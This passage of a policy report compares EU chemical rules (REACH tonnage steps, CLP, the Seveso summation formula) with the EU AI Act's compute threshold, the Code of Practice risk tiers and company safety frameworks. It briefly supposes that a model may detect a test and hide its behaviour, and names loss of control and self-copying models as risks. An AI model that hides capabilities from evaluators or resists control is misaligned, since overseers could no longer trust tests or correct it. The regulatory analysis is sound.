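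Financial history can also mislead regulators, as it did when stress tests assumed that interest rates would fall. But regulators learned of that mistake within a year or so, from a bank failure that cost the deposit insurance fund roughly $20 billion, and they could compensate depositors in full.

Size is also a better proxy for harm in finance than in AI. A bank with $1 billion in assets owes too little to bring down the financial system by itself, whereas a developer with forty employees could release a model that helps someone make a weapon. A model, unlike a loan, can also be copied. When GE Capital sold its businesses, it stopped bearing their risks, and a regulator could look for those risks on the buyers' books. If a developer publishes a model's parameters and later withdraws the model or shuts down, anyone who downloaded it still has all its capabilities, and no regulator has a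 list of those people.

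## Tonnage and hazard class in chemical regulation

Financial regulators can measure most of what they care about in money, but chemical regulators need two measures, because the harm a substance does depends on how dangerous it is and how much of it people encounter. EU law uses hazard classes for danger and tonnage for exposure, and some rules combine the two.

### Buying data by the tonne

The main law is REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. Under the text in FAOLEX (2023), a legal database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The higher the tonnage, the more information the company must provide.

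| Tonnes a year, per company | Minimum information | Typical addition at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Basic data set, with a reduced version for some older substances | Short tests for acute poisoning and genetic damage |
| 10 or more | A larger data set and a chemical safety assessment | A 28-day animal study |
| 100 or more | The same, plus proposals for longer tests | A 90-day animal study |
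| 1,000 or more | The same, plus proposals for the most demanding tests | Studies of fertility over a generation, and sometimes of cancer |

From 100 tonnes, companies submit plans for the longer tests instead of results. ECHA decides which tests should go ahead, and outsiders have 45 days to send in existing studies that might make an animal test unnecessary.

The recitals in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) explain that data requirements depend on volume because it indicates how much contact people and the environment may have with a substance. They also limit the duty to assess risks to companies above a certain volume so that those companies can afford it, which makes tonnage a proxy for ability to pay as well as exposure.

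The EU requires more data as a company's annual tonnage of a substance crosses set thresholds. A company that raises its imports of a solvent from 8 to 12 tonnes a year must tell ECHA what extra information it needs as soon as it reaches 10 tonnes, and must also carry out a safety assessment. This gives a company importing 9.9 tonnes good reason not to import more.

The safety assessment screens substances in two stages, first by tonnage and then by hazard. Every company above 10 tonnes must assess its substance's hazards. If the substance falls into certain hazard classes, or is toxic and builds up in living things without breaking down, the company must also estimate people's exposure and the resulting risk.

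Tonnage is only a rough measure of exposure. REACH counts it separately for each company, so if twenty importers each bring in 0.9 tonnes of a substance, 18 tonnes enter the EU and nobody has to register it. Tonnage can also overstate exposure, since a thousand tonnes sealed inside factory pipes may reach fewer people than five tonnes in a household spray. The law partly corrects for this by requiring less data on intermediates (substances that a factory converts into other substances) if companies keep them rigorously contained.

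### Hazard at any quantity

A separate regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP) has no minimum tonnage. Under it, companies must classify, label and package any substance before selling it in the EU, according to Cyprus's Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance. ECHA says they must also notify the agency of hazardous substances they put on the market.

The classes cover hazards such as explosiveness, acute toxicity and carcinogenicity. Classification alone does not ban a substance. Kättström, Beronius and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification* that CLP sets the hazard criteria, and other laws use the results to impose their own duties. Legislators can then regulate different products without creating a new test for carcinogens each time.

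Companies classify many chemicals themselves. *The Classification and Labelling Inventory*, a guide from Ireland's workplace-safety regulator, the HSA, distinguishes classifications that the EU has harmonised from those that companies submit. Where the EU has not harmonised a classification, two suppliers can classify the same substance differently.

A hazard trigger without a tonnage threshold also depends on someone having looked for the hazard. CLP relies mainly on existing information and generally does not require new toxicity tests. REACH does require tests, with more of them at higher tonnages. Suppose a company sells five tonnes a year of a substance that causes cancer after long exposure. CLP covers the substance in principle, but the standard REACH requirements include long-term cancer studies only from 1,000 tonnes a year, so the label may lack a cancer warning because nobody has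 done the study.

REACH also identifies substances of very high concern by their properties, including those known or presumed to cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, and those that persist and accumulate in the environment. Authorities can add others case by case if there is scientific evidence of probable serious effects of equivalent concern. This allows the list to cover some hazards that the regulation does not name, although someone still has to produce the evidence.

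Volume matters only later, when ECHA recommends which of these substances should need authorisation. It normally gives priority to high volumes, to uses that spread a substance widely, and to substances that persist and accumulate. A high tonnage can therefore raise a substance's priority, but a low tonnage does not change its classification as a carcinogen. ECHA also considers how many applications it can handle. Once a substance is on the authorisation list and a set date has passed, a company generally needs permission to keep using it. The company must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

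### Predicting hazards in small volumes

Annex III of REACH combines hazard with quantity for substances registered at 1 to 10 tonnes a year. It applies to "phase-in" substances, broadly those already on the market before REACH. Many of these need only data on physical and chemical properties, such as melting point and flammability, and any relevant information the company already has. New substances need the full basic data set.

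*Criteria for Substances Registered in Quantities Between 1 and 10 Tonnes* (2020), the British version of Annex III, requires the full set for older substances too if they meet either of two conditions. The first is a prediction that the substance probably causes cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or is one of the persistent substances of concern. The second is a prediction of any health or environmental hazard, combined with a use that spreads the substance widely, especially in consumer products.

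The predictions can come from computer models that estimate a substance's properties from its molecular structure. ECHA publishes an inventory of substances that may meet the conditions. HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace-safety regulator, points out that the inventory does not account for how companies use a substance. A listed substance may still qualify for the reduced data set if it is outside the most serious hazard groups and its use does not spread it widely.

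In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 older low-tonnage substances are hazardous. The model correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Companies then have to provide full data on the 170 flagged substances, and the model misses 20 hazardous ones. Requiring full data on all 1,000 would mean 830 more sets of tests, about 42 for each extra hazardous substance identified.

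Whether those tests are worthwhile depends on how much harm the 20 substances could do, which is hard to know before testing them. Predictions are also likely to be least reliable for unusual molecules, because the models are trained on data from substances that scientists have already tested.

### Adding up the hazards at one site

The Seveso III directive, which aims to prevent major industrial accidents, combines quantity and hazard in a formula. It takes its name from the Italian town where an accident at a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The directive gives each dangerous substance or category a limit for lower-tier duties and usually a higher one for upper-tier duties, such as preparing a detailed safety report. A site that reaches the limit for one substance is covered. If it doesn't, its operator adds up how close each substance comes:

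q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + ... + qₙ/Qₙ ≥ 1

Here q is the largest quantity of a substance likely to be on the site at one time, and Q is the limit for that substance. Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia.

| Tier | Chlorine | Ammonia | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6/10 = 0.6 | 25/50 = 0.5 | 1.1 | Applies |
| Upper | 6/25 = 0.24 | 25/200 = 0.125 | 0.365 | Does not apply |

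Neither gas reaches its own limit, but together they bring the site under the lower-tier duties. If the directive did not count substances together, a company could avoid it by holding many different poisons, each just below its limit.

The limits reflect how dangerous each substance is. The limit is one kilogram for dioxins and 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. The lower-tier limit for petrol and similar fuels is 2,500 tonnes. Dividing the quantity of each substance by its limit puts them all on one scale.

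Operators calculate separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the directive applies if any of the three reaches 1. A site with 0.18 tonnes of phosgene (a poison gas with a limit of 0.3 tonnes) and 25 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas (limit 50 tonnes) scores 0.6 for health hazards and 0.5 for physical hazards. Neither sum reaches 1, so the site is not covered. Keeping the sums separate makes the results easier to interpret, but it could miss a site where a fire would release the poison.

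The directive sets quantity limits by general hazard category, except for 48 named entries that have their own limits. Chlorine's lower-tier limit is 10 tonnes, although its toxic category would otherwise give it a limit of 50. Methanol's is 500 tonnes, ten times the limit for the same category. If a substance falls outside the classification system but could cause a similar accident, the operator must provisionally treat it like the closest category or named substance, which covers new hazards before they are listed.

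### Where the tonnage steps fall short

The gaps in REACH data are, by design, largest for low-tonnage substances. This is reasonable if those substances are low-risk, but a very potent substance can be dangerous in small volumes. Suppose companies sell 1,000 tonnes of one substance and 5 tonnes of another that is harmful at a thousandth of the dose. If the same share of each reaches people, the smaller volume contains five times as many harmful doses, yet REACH requires far less data on it.

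Carlos de Prada, who directs the Spanish campaign Hogar sin Tóxicos ("Home without Toxics"), makes a similar criticism in El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026). He says that some endocrine disruptors, substances that interfere with hormones, can have effects at very low concentrations, and that more than ten years can pass between the first signs that a substance is dangerous and a restriction. These are a campaigner's claims and don't measure how often REACH fails, but its tonnage steps are likely to miss some substances that are harmful at low concentrations.

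Even where a company has to submit data, ECHA first checks only that the registration is complete. It normally has three weeks to do so, and the law bars it from assessing the quality or adequacy of the data at this stage. If ECHA raises no objection in that time, the company can start production. ECHA examines a share of registrations more closely later, so a weak study can support sales for some time before anyone challenges it.

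Compliance with the classification rules also looks poor in some markets. An EU document in IPEX, a database shared by European parliaments, reports that 75% of 2,752 inspected products broke the rules. The figure comes from a passage about online sales, and inspectors often choose products they already suspect, so the rate for all products may be lower. Still, it shows that applying a rule at any tonnage does not ensure that companies obey it.

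De Prada also warns that when the EU restricts a substance, companies may replace it with a similar one that scientists have studied less. For example, the EU restricted bisphenol A in thermal receipt paper from January 2020, and many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, a close chemical relative. In 2023, the EU identified bisphenol S as a substance of very high concern too. Regulators can reduce this problem by assessing related substances as a group, and REACH already lets companies use data on one substance to predict the properties of a similar one.

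Another gap is polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics. REACH exempts them from registration until there is a practical, scientific way to select the risky ones. Almost twenty years later they are still exempt, though companies must register some of their ingredients.

### The revision that the Commission dropped

The European Commission announced a revision of REACH in 2020 and postponed it several times. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal watchdog, rejected a first version in September 2025, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). On April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, because companies needed legal certainty.

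Digi24's *Comisia Europeană vrea să modifice legislația europeană privind siguranța chimicalelor eludând Parlamentul*, citing Politico, reports that industry-friendly groups opposed reopening the law because they feared uncertainty for business. Groups on the left opposed it because they feared that a more right-wing Parliament would weaken the protections.

The Commission can still amend the annexes to REACH without a vote in Parliament. National Law Review reports that the Commission could use this power to require more data on low-tonnage substances, while polymer registration appears to be no longer under consideration. The tonnage thresholds are in the main articles, so the Commission can change what companies must do at 1 tonne much more easily than it can change the 1-tonne threshold.

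It may also address mixtures. REACH mostly assesses one substance at a time and has no equivalent of the Seveso sum for the many substances people are exposed to in daily life. If someone's exposure to each of ten similar substances is 30% of the safe level, each looks acceptable, but together they come to three times the safe level. A mixture assessment factor would tighten the limit for each substance to allow for the others. With a factor of 5, exposure to each could be at most 20% of its safe level. National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* says the Commission's environment department drew attention to research on the idea in August 2026, but that it is unclear whether an amendment will follow.

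### What an AI regulator could borrow

The EU wrote these rules for substances, so any lesson for AI is an inference from how they work. Tonnage indicates exposure to a substance but not its toxicity, so the number of users is a closer match for it than training compute is. Like tonnage, training compute is a number that a company can calculate and a law can divide into steps, but it indicates what a model can do, not how many people use it. An AI law modelled on REACH might require a basic safety report at a million users and long-term studies of users' wellbeing at a hundred million.

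An AI law that applies above a certain number of users would also have to account for hazard, because the number of users is a poor guide to the danger from weapons. The Seveso Directive does this by setting lower quantity thresholds for more dangerous substances. The AI law could likewise set a high user threshold for a model whose main risk is emotional dependence and a very low one for a model that can write exploits. For a model that can help with a biological weapon, the sensible threshold might be a single user, and the rule would then depend on hazard alone.

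Training compute is more like the structural predictions in Annex III. Both are used to estimate a hazard from how something is made, before anyone has tested it. Annex III uses the prediction only to decide who must supply more data, which is close to the role Heim and Koessler give compute.

A compute trigger's false negatives could also be reduced by following Annex III, under which low-tonnage substances are screened for hazards instead of all being ignored. A regulator could require a short check of models below the compute threshold for warning signs, such as training data rich in virology or a high score on a quick hacking test, and fully evaluate only the models that show one. This would catch some specialised models at a modest cost, but it would miss dangers that nobody knew how to predict.

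The Seveso formula is harder to adapt to capability scores. In the earlier example of four fields, each with a threshold of 80, dividing each score by 80 and adding the results would catch both the specialist and the all-rounder. But it would also catch a model that scored only 20 in every field, since 4 × 20/80 = 1. Two poison gases, each at half its limit, can contribute to the same accident, but a little skill in each of four fields may not enable any attack.

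Chemical hazard tests are also more standardised than evaluations of AI models. REACH generally requires companies to use recognised test methods, and their toxicity tests must follow the principles of good laboratory practice. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and pass marks. Chemical test results are also easier to reuse. Companies can share one set of results for pure chlorine because its properties are the same whoever makes it. A developer can change a model's abilities with a few days of fine-tuning, so earlier results may no longer apply. AI tests can also mislead because a model, unlike a chemical, may detect the test and hide what it would otherwise do.

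CLP covers hazardous substances at any tonnage, but it often relies on REACH to produce the evidence that a substance is hazardous. A domain-specific AI trigger would also need a source of evidence. If a law covered every AI model with dangerous biological capabilities but required no tests, it would mainly reach developers who had looked for those capabilities, and others would have a reason not to look.

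## How the EU AI Act combines a compute presumption with named risks

Like REACH, the EU AI Act starts with a quantity that companies can calculate. It uses training compute to determine which models come under its strictest rules, then requires their developers to look for particular hazards, such as help with biological weapons. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone and simplify other duties, but did not change the wording of this trigger. On August 2, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the rules for these models.

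### From general-purpose to high-impact

These rules apply only to general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines without giving developers anything to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a rough test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data typically takes about that much compute.

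Evidence about what a model does can override the test. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech. It produces text and exceeds the 10^23 FLOP figure, but it isn't general-purpose because it performs only one task. Conversely, a model below that figure is general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

This first step excludes narrow specialists. A model that only designs proteins falls outside these rules however dangerous its designs are, and so would a model that only finds software flaws. The definition also excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. The Commission reduces the effect of this exclusion by treating a model's life as starting with its main training run, so the duties can cover a model before its release. It is less clear how they would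 cover a powerful model that a company only ever meant to use internally.

The Act calls the developer of a general-purpose model a "provider". A provider's basic duties are to document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The stricter rules depend on a second test, and the European Commission's *Article 51* gives its current wording. A general-purpose model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission's guidelines confirm that the level of capability required will change as models improve, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same until someone amends it.

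The Act also defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models. It is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. If a cheap model can write the same exploits as the most advanced one, its provider could argue that the risk is no longer "specific" to the most advanced models, although more people can now cause the harm. In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission also counts risks from "other models that have an equivalent impact", which it could cite in reply.

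### Notification and the exception

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the guidelines ask them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. The notice must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider calculated it.

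A provider that expects to stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold has to keep tracking its training compute, because the Commission treats later versions from the same provider as the same model and adds further training to the total. If a model starts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and receives three updates of 5 × 10^23 FLOP each, its total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider must notify the Commission.

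The Commission's guidelines are more lenient towards companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning a published model to improve its hacking ability would take a tiny fraction of that, so this test would not cover whoever did it.

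The European Commission's *Article 52* also lets a provider argue that its model is an exception. The argument must come with the notification and show that the model presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The simplest approach is to show that the model isn't among the most advanced, though the guidelines don't specify how far behind it has to be. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises adding details such as architecture, number of parameters and training data. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

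A provider could instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but deny that they create systemic risks. The Commission rules out the most obvious argument for this, that safeguards already control the danger. If a model could explain how to make a pathogen but refuses to, the provider can't use the refusals to escape classification. The refusals count only as part of the risk reduction that the Act requires. This is sensible, because a provider exempted for promising safeguards would have no duty under these rules to keep them working.

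The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if the Commission accepts it. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. A slow decision therefore burdens the provider. If the Commission took four months to agree that a model was harmless, the provider would have to follow rules meant for dangerous models during that time.

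### Designation below the line

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 experts who advise it. Article 90 lets the panel raise an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Evidence about one danger, such as a model's ability to break into hospital networks, can therefore start the designation process. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from the provider.

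The decision itself rests on the criteria in Annex XIII, most of which are general.

| Annex XIII criterion | What it mainly indicates |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Scale |
| Quality or size of the training data | Scale |
| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | Scale |
| Types of input and output, such as biological sequences | Range of uses, sometimes a particular danger |
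| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | Capability, general or specific |
| Reach, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Exposure |
| Number of registered end users | Exposure |

No criterion mentions weapons or cyberattack, although evaluations of either would fit under the fifth. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which matters for AI agents that act on computers without constant supervision. *Article 51*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's annotated copy of the article, includes a recital (an explanatory passage) that calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so the Commission has no fixed weights to follow. This flexibility lets the Commission respond to unforeseen dangers, but the provider of a small model can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate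 the model.

A model below the compute threshold can also go unnoticed. Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, from the moment it has them. But according to the Commission's guidelines, only compute figures can oblige a provider to notify until the Commission adopts further benchmarks. A provider that matched the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would have no duty to tell the Commission. If the Commission then designated the model under Annex XIII, the systemic-risk duties would begin only when the provider learned of the decision.

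Six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. Article 52 contains no matching procedure for a model that entered the class through the compute presumption and has since fallen behind the frontier, which is odd because the law defines the class relative to the current frontier.

### Where the named harms come in

Article 55 requires providers of models in the systemic-risk class to evaluate them, including by having testers attack them to find weaknesses. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattack. The article names no particular harm to look for. Another recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces gives examples, including weapons, cyberattack, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation, and says that systemic risks are not limited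 to these.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific tasks. The Code is voluntary. The experts who led the drafting of its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describe the chapter as one way to comply, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Providers that sign the chapter and have a model in the class must assess four risks.

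| Risk | What the provider has to consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help with attacks or accidents, for example by reducing the skill an attacker needs |
| Loss of control | People becoming unable to direct, change or shut down the model reliably |
| Cyber offence | Help with large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do |

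The four risks determine only what a provider must examine after the compute trigger has selected its model. A provider whose model is very poor at biology still has to consider biological weapons, although this may take little effort. The chapter generally calls for state-of-the-art methods, but allows simpler ones if they can conclusively rule out the risk.

Signatories must also look for risks outside the list. They start from broad types of harm, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, and use what they know about the model to decide which could become systemic. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Anderljung and colleagues recommended a similar duty to search for unnamed hazards.

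The provider then defines risk tiers for each of the four listed risks. The tiers must describe capabilities, the provider must be able to measure them, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached. An invented set for cyber offence might look like this:

1. The model exploits known flaws in simple programs.
2. It finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended software.
3. It completes an attack on a defended company network without human help.

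If a model has reached the second tier, its provider must judge whether the risk is acceptable, taking account of safeguards and leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it before releasing the model. The provider can watch for the third tier as the model improves. For risks outside the list of four, a provider can use other criteria if tiers don't suit those risks.

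The EU therefore uses domain-specific thresholds, but the companies write them. Two providers with equally capable models could put their tiers in different places, and one could make its third tier so demanding that no model would reach it for years. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can compare the tiers because signatories submit their safety frameworks and a report on each model. But the office has to notice and challenge a badly placed tier, whereas a threshold in the Act would bind every provider from the start.

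Most of the leading Western developers have signed. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign still have the Article 55 duties, and the European Commission expects them to report how they intend to comply. The list of four risks doesn't bind them, but a provider that never considered cyberattack would struggle to claim it had assessed its model's systemic risks.

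### Two models on the same route

Two hypothetical language models, both reaching the EU market for the first time in December 2026, show how the steps work together. Model A took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the same as Llama 3.1 405B, and performs like it. Model B took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as DeepSeek-V3. Its general scores are middling, but its developer has made it about as good at hacking as the leading models.

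| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Is it general-purpose? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the Act presume high-impact capabilities? | Yes, at 3.8 times the line | No, at a third of the line |
| Must the provider notify? | Yes | No |
| Do the Article 55 duties apply at release? | Yes | No |
| What could reverse this? | An accepted argument for an exception | Designation by the Commission |

On these facts, the law is initially stricter with the model that is probably less dangerous. Model A's provider has a good case for an exception. Llama 3.1 405B was near the frontier in July 2024, but by December 2026 it is more than two years behind. The provider could show a wide gap in coding, science and long tasks by submitting the model's results on current benchmarks alongside those of the leading models. In 2024, the same scores would have supported the presumption.

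Some evidence would weaken that case. The Commission would take into account that the model is well above the compute threshold. If Model A's general scores were low but its biology or hacking results matched those of the leading models, the low average would be a poor measure of its risk. A plan to train the model further could also undermine the argument, since the Commission assesses the capabilities a provider expects as well as those the model already has.

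Model B qualifies if it is enough to match "the most advanced models" in one dangerous field, but not if a model has to match them across all fields. The recital on classification supports the second reading, because the benchmarks it describes are meant to predict a model's generality as well as its capabilities and risks. But Article 51 also allows designation for an equivalent impact, which looks like the stronger legal basis for designating a model with one dangerous skill.

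The most useful evidence on whether to designate Model B would be an independent test of complete attacks, because a model can do well on short hacking tasks and still fall behind in a longer attack, as DeepSeek V4-Pro did. The case for designation would be strong if Model B got through a simulated company network as often as the leading models did, using tools anyone could obtain, and much weaker if it stalled halfway or needed an expert's guidance. Registrations by 10,000 EU businesses would also count in favour of designation, although they would not be evidence of hacking ability.

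The timing of a designation could matter as much as the evidence for it. Suppose an outside evaluator reports Model B's hacking skill in February, the scientific panel raises an alert in March, and the Commission designates the model in June. By then the provider will have sold the model for six months without having to carry out the Article 55 risk assessment.

The two real models with these compute figures came out before August 2, 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. According to the European Commission, the Act does not apply to models released before that date until August 2, 2027.

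### The dispute over 10^25

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the Act's thresholds, including the one for compute, and to add benchmarks and other indicators when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission decides when a change is necessary. It would make the change through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law, though the European Parliament and the EU's national governments normally have three months to object. The article doesn't specify whether the compute threshold should go up or down, but a definition tied to the most advanced models favours raising it as training runs grow.

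The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), assembled 15 outside experts in September 2024 to explore the options. In October 2025 it published six of their studies, none of which represents the Commission's position. One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It advises against using compute to track a particular level of capability, because algorithmic efficiency keeps improving. Lennart Heim, who wrote the earlier case for compute thresholds with Koessler, co-wrote the study.

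By that standard, 10^25 is far too low. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will exceed it by the end of 2026, roughly four to eight times the number that Erben and colleagues want to cover. Even 10^26 might be too low, since Epoch AI's central projection is that about 30 notable models will exceed it by the start of 2027. If only 20 of the 77 models match the most advanced, providers of the other 57 could each claim an exception that was meant to be rare, and the Commission would have to examine every claim separately.

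Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that compute has become less closely related to capability, and that developers update models so often that it is hard to tell new models from revised ones. They concede that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They still consider compute the best measure available before release, and propose counting all computation that directly contributes to the released model's parameters unless there is a clear reason to exclude it.

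Other JRC studies look for measures to use alongside compute. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) score models in separate areas, such as logical reasoning, and combine the scores into one measure of generality. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but it would probably miss Model B if used as a test for danger. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study, which proposes counting the people who use a model.

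By early 2026, the Commission seemed ready to reconsider the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether that meant no decision in 2026.

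The review may not change the compute threshold. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which reflects the technology of late 2023, but that the Commission had not promised to do so. He presents the dispute as a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. Predictability is a stronger argument against lowering the threshold than against raising it. A developer that had planned to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP could acquire new duties if the threshold fell, whereas raising it would only release companies from duties they had prepared for.

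The EU legislature could have changed the 10^25 threshold when it amended the Act, but the consolidated text of July 27 still contains it. The amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

Since August, the Commission's reported steps have concerned enforcement. It can now demand information, test models, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if those aren't enough. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,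 whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with €100 million up to €15 million.

In late August, the Commission asked companies for information about their safety and security measures. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and noted that the requests did not imply any violation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments and said its rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

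Some campaigners want the Commission to concentrate on fewer companies whatever the threshold. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The Commission can do this without amending the Act, by choosing whom to question and test first. Companies with less capable models would still have to comply but would receive less attention.

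Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove Model A from the presumption, so its provider would not have to argue for an exception, but it would not affect Model B. Lowering it to 3 × 10^24 would catch Model B along with many ordinary models. The Commission could target models like Model B more precisely by using its power to add benchmarks. For example, it could require providers below the threshold to notify it if a model reached a set score on a recognised test of complete cyberattacks. This would add a domain-specific trigger for notification, which at present only a compute count makes mandatory. It would also need tests that providers could run cheaply and could not easily game. A delegated act adopted in December 2026 would normally take effect no earlier than March 2027.

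## How company safety frameworks combine named capabilities with general checks

AI companies were publishing their own danger levels before the EU Code of Practice called for risk tiers. Their frontier safety frameworks are organised around named dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the rule for when to test for these dangers usually depends on how capable a model is in general. Companies need such a rule because they can't repeat all their biology and hacking tests every day.

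### Effective-compute checkpoints

OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework that graded models from low to critical on four kinds of risk. A rise in any one grade was enough to bring new duties, because abilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate. OpenAI used general progress to decide when to test. It promised new tests after any major algorithmic breakthrough and whenever effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as extra operations, more than doubled.

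Anthropic had a similar rule with a higher compute threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The second condition covered gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which add little compute. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold rise in effective compute or every three months of fine-tuning.

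Such checkpoints arrive more often when effective compute grows faster. If it grows by a factor of G a year, a checkpoint at every k-fold increase arrives every 12 × ln(k) / ln(G) months. If a developer's training compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, like that of the largest runs in Epoch AI's data, and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, G is 4.6 × 3, or 13.8.

| Step | Framework | Months between tests |
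|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | OpenAI, 2023 | 3.2 |
| 4-fold | Anthropic, 2024 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Google DeepMind, 2024 | 8.2 |

A model could cross a dangerous threshold between checkpoints without anyone noticing. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, therefore included a sixfold buffer so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. A model that passes with a sixfold margin in effective compute will still have a 1.5-fold margin at the next checkpoint, after a fourfold increase. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. It removed the fourfold rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

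### General triggers in OpenAI's 2025 framework

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI chooses fields using the five conditions described earlier, which it drew partly from Meta's framework. One condition is that a capability must be measurable, so a danger that nobody can test for yet can't become a tracked category, however severe it might be. OpenAI puts some of these dangers in its research categories.

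Most of OpenAI's research categories can add to the safeguards a model needs but can't trigger them on their own. For example, a model that can carry out long plans without direction needs no special safeguards for that ability alone. But if it also reaches the High level in a tracked field (biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement), OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend.

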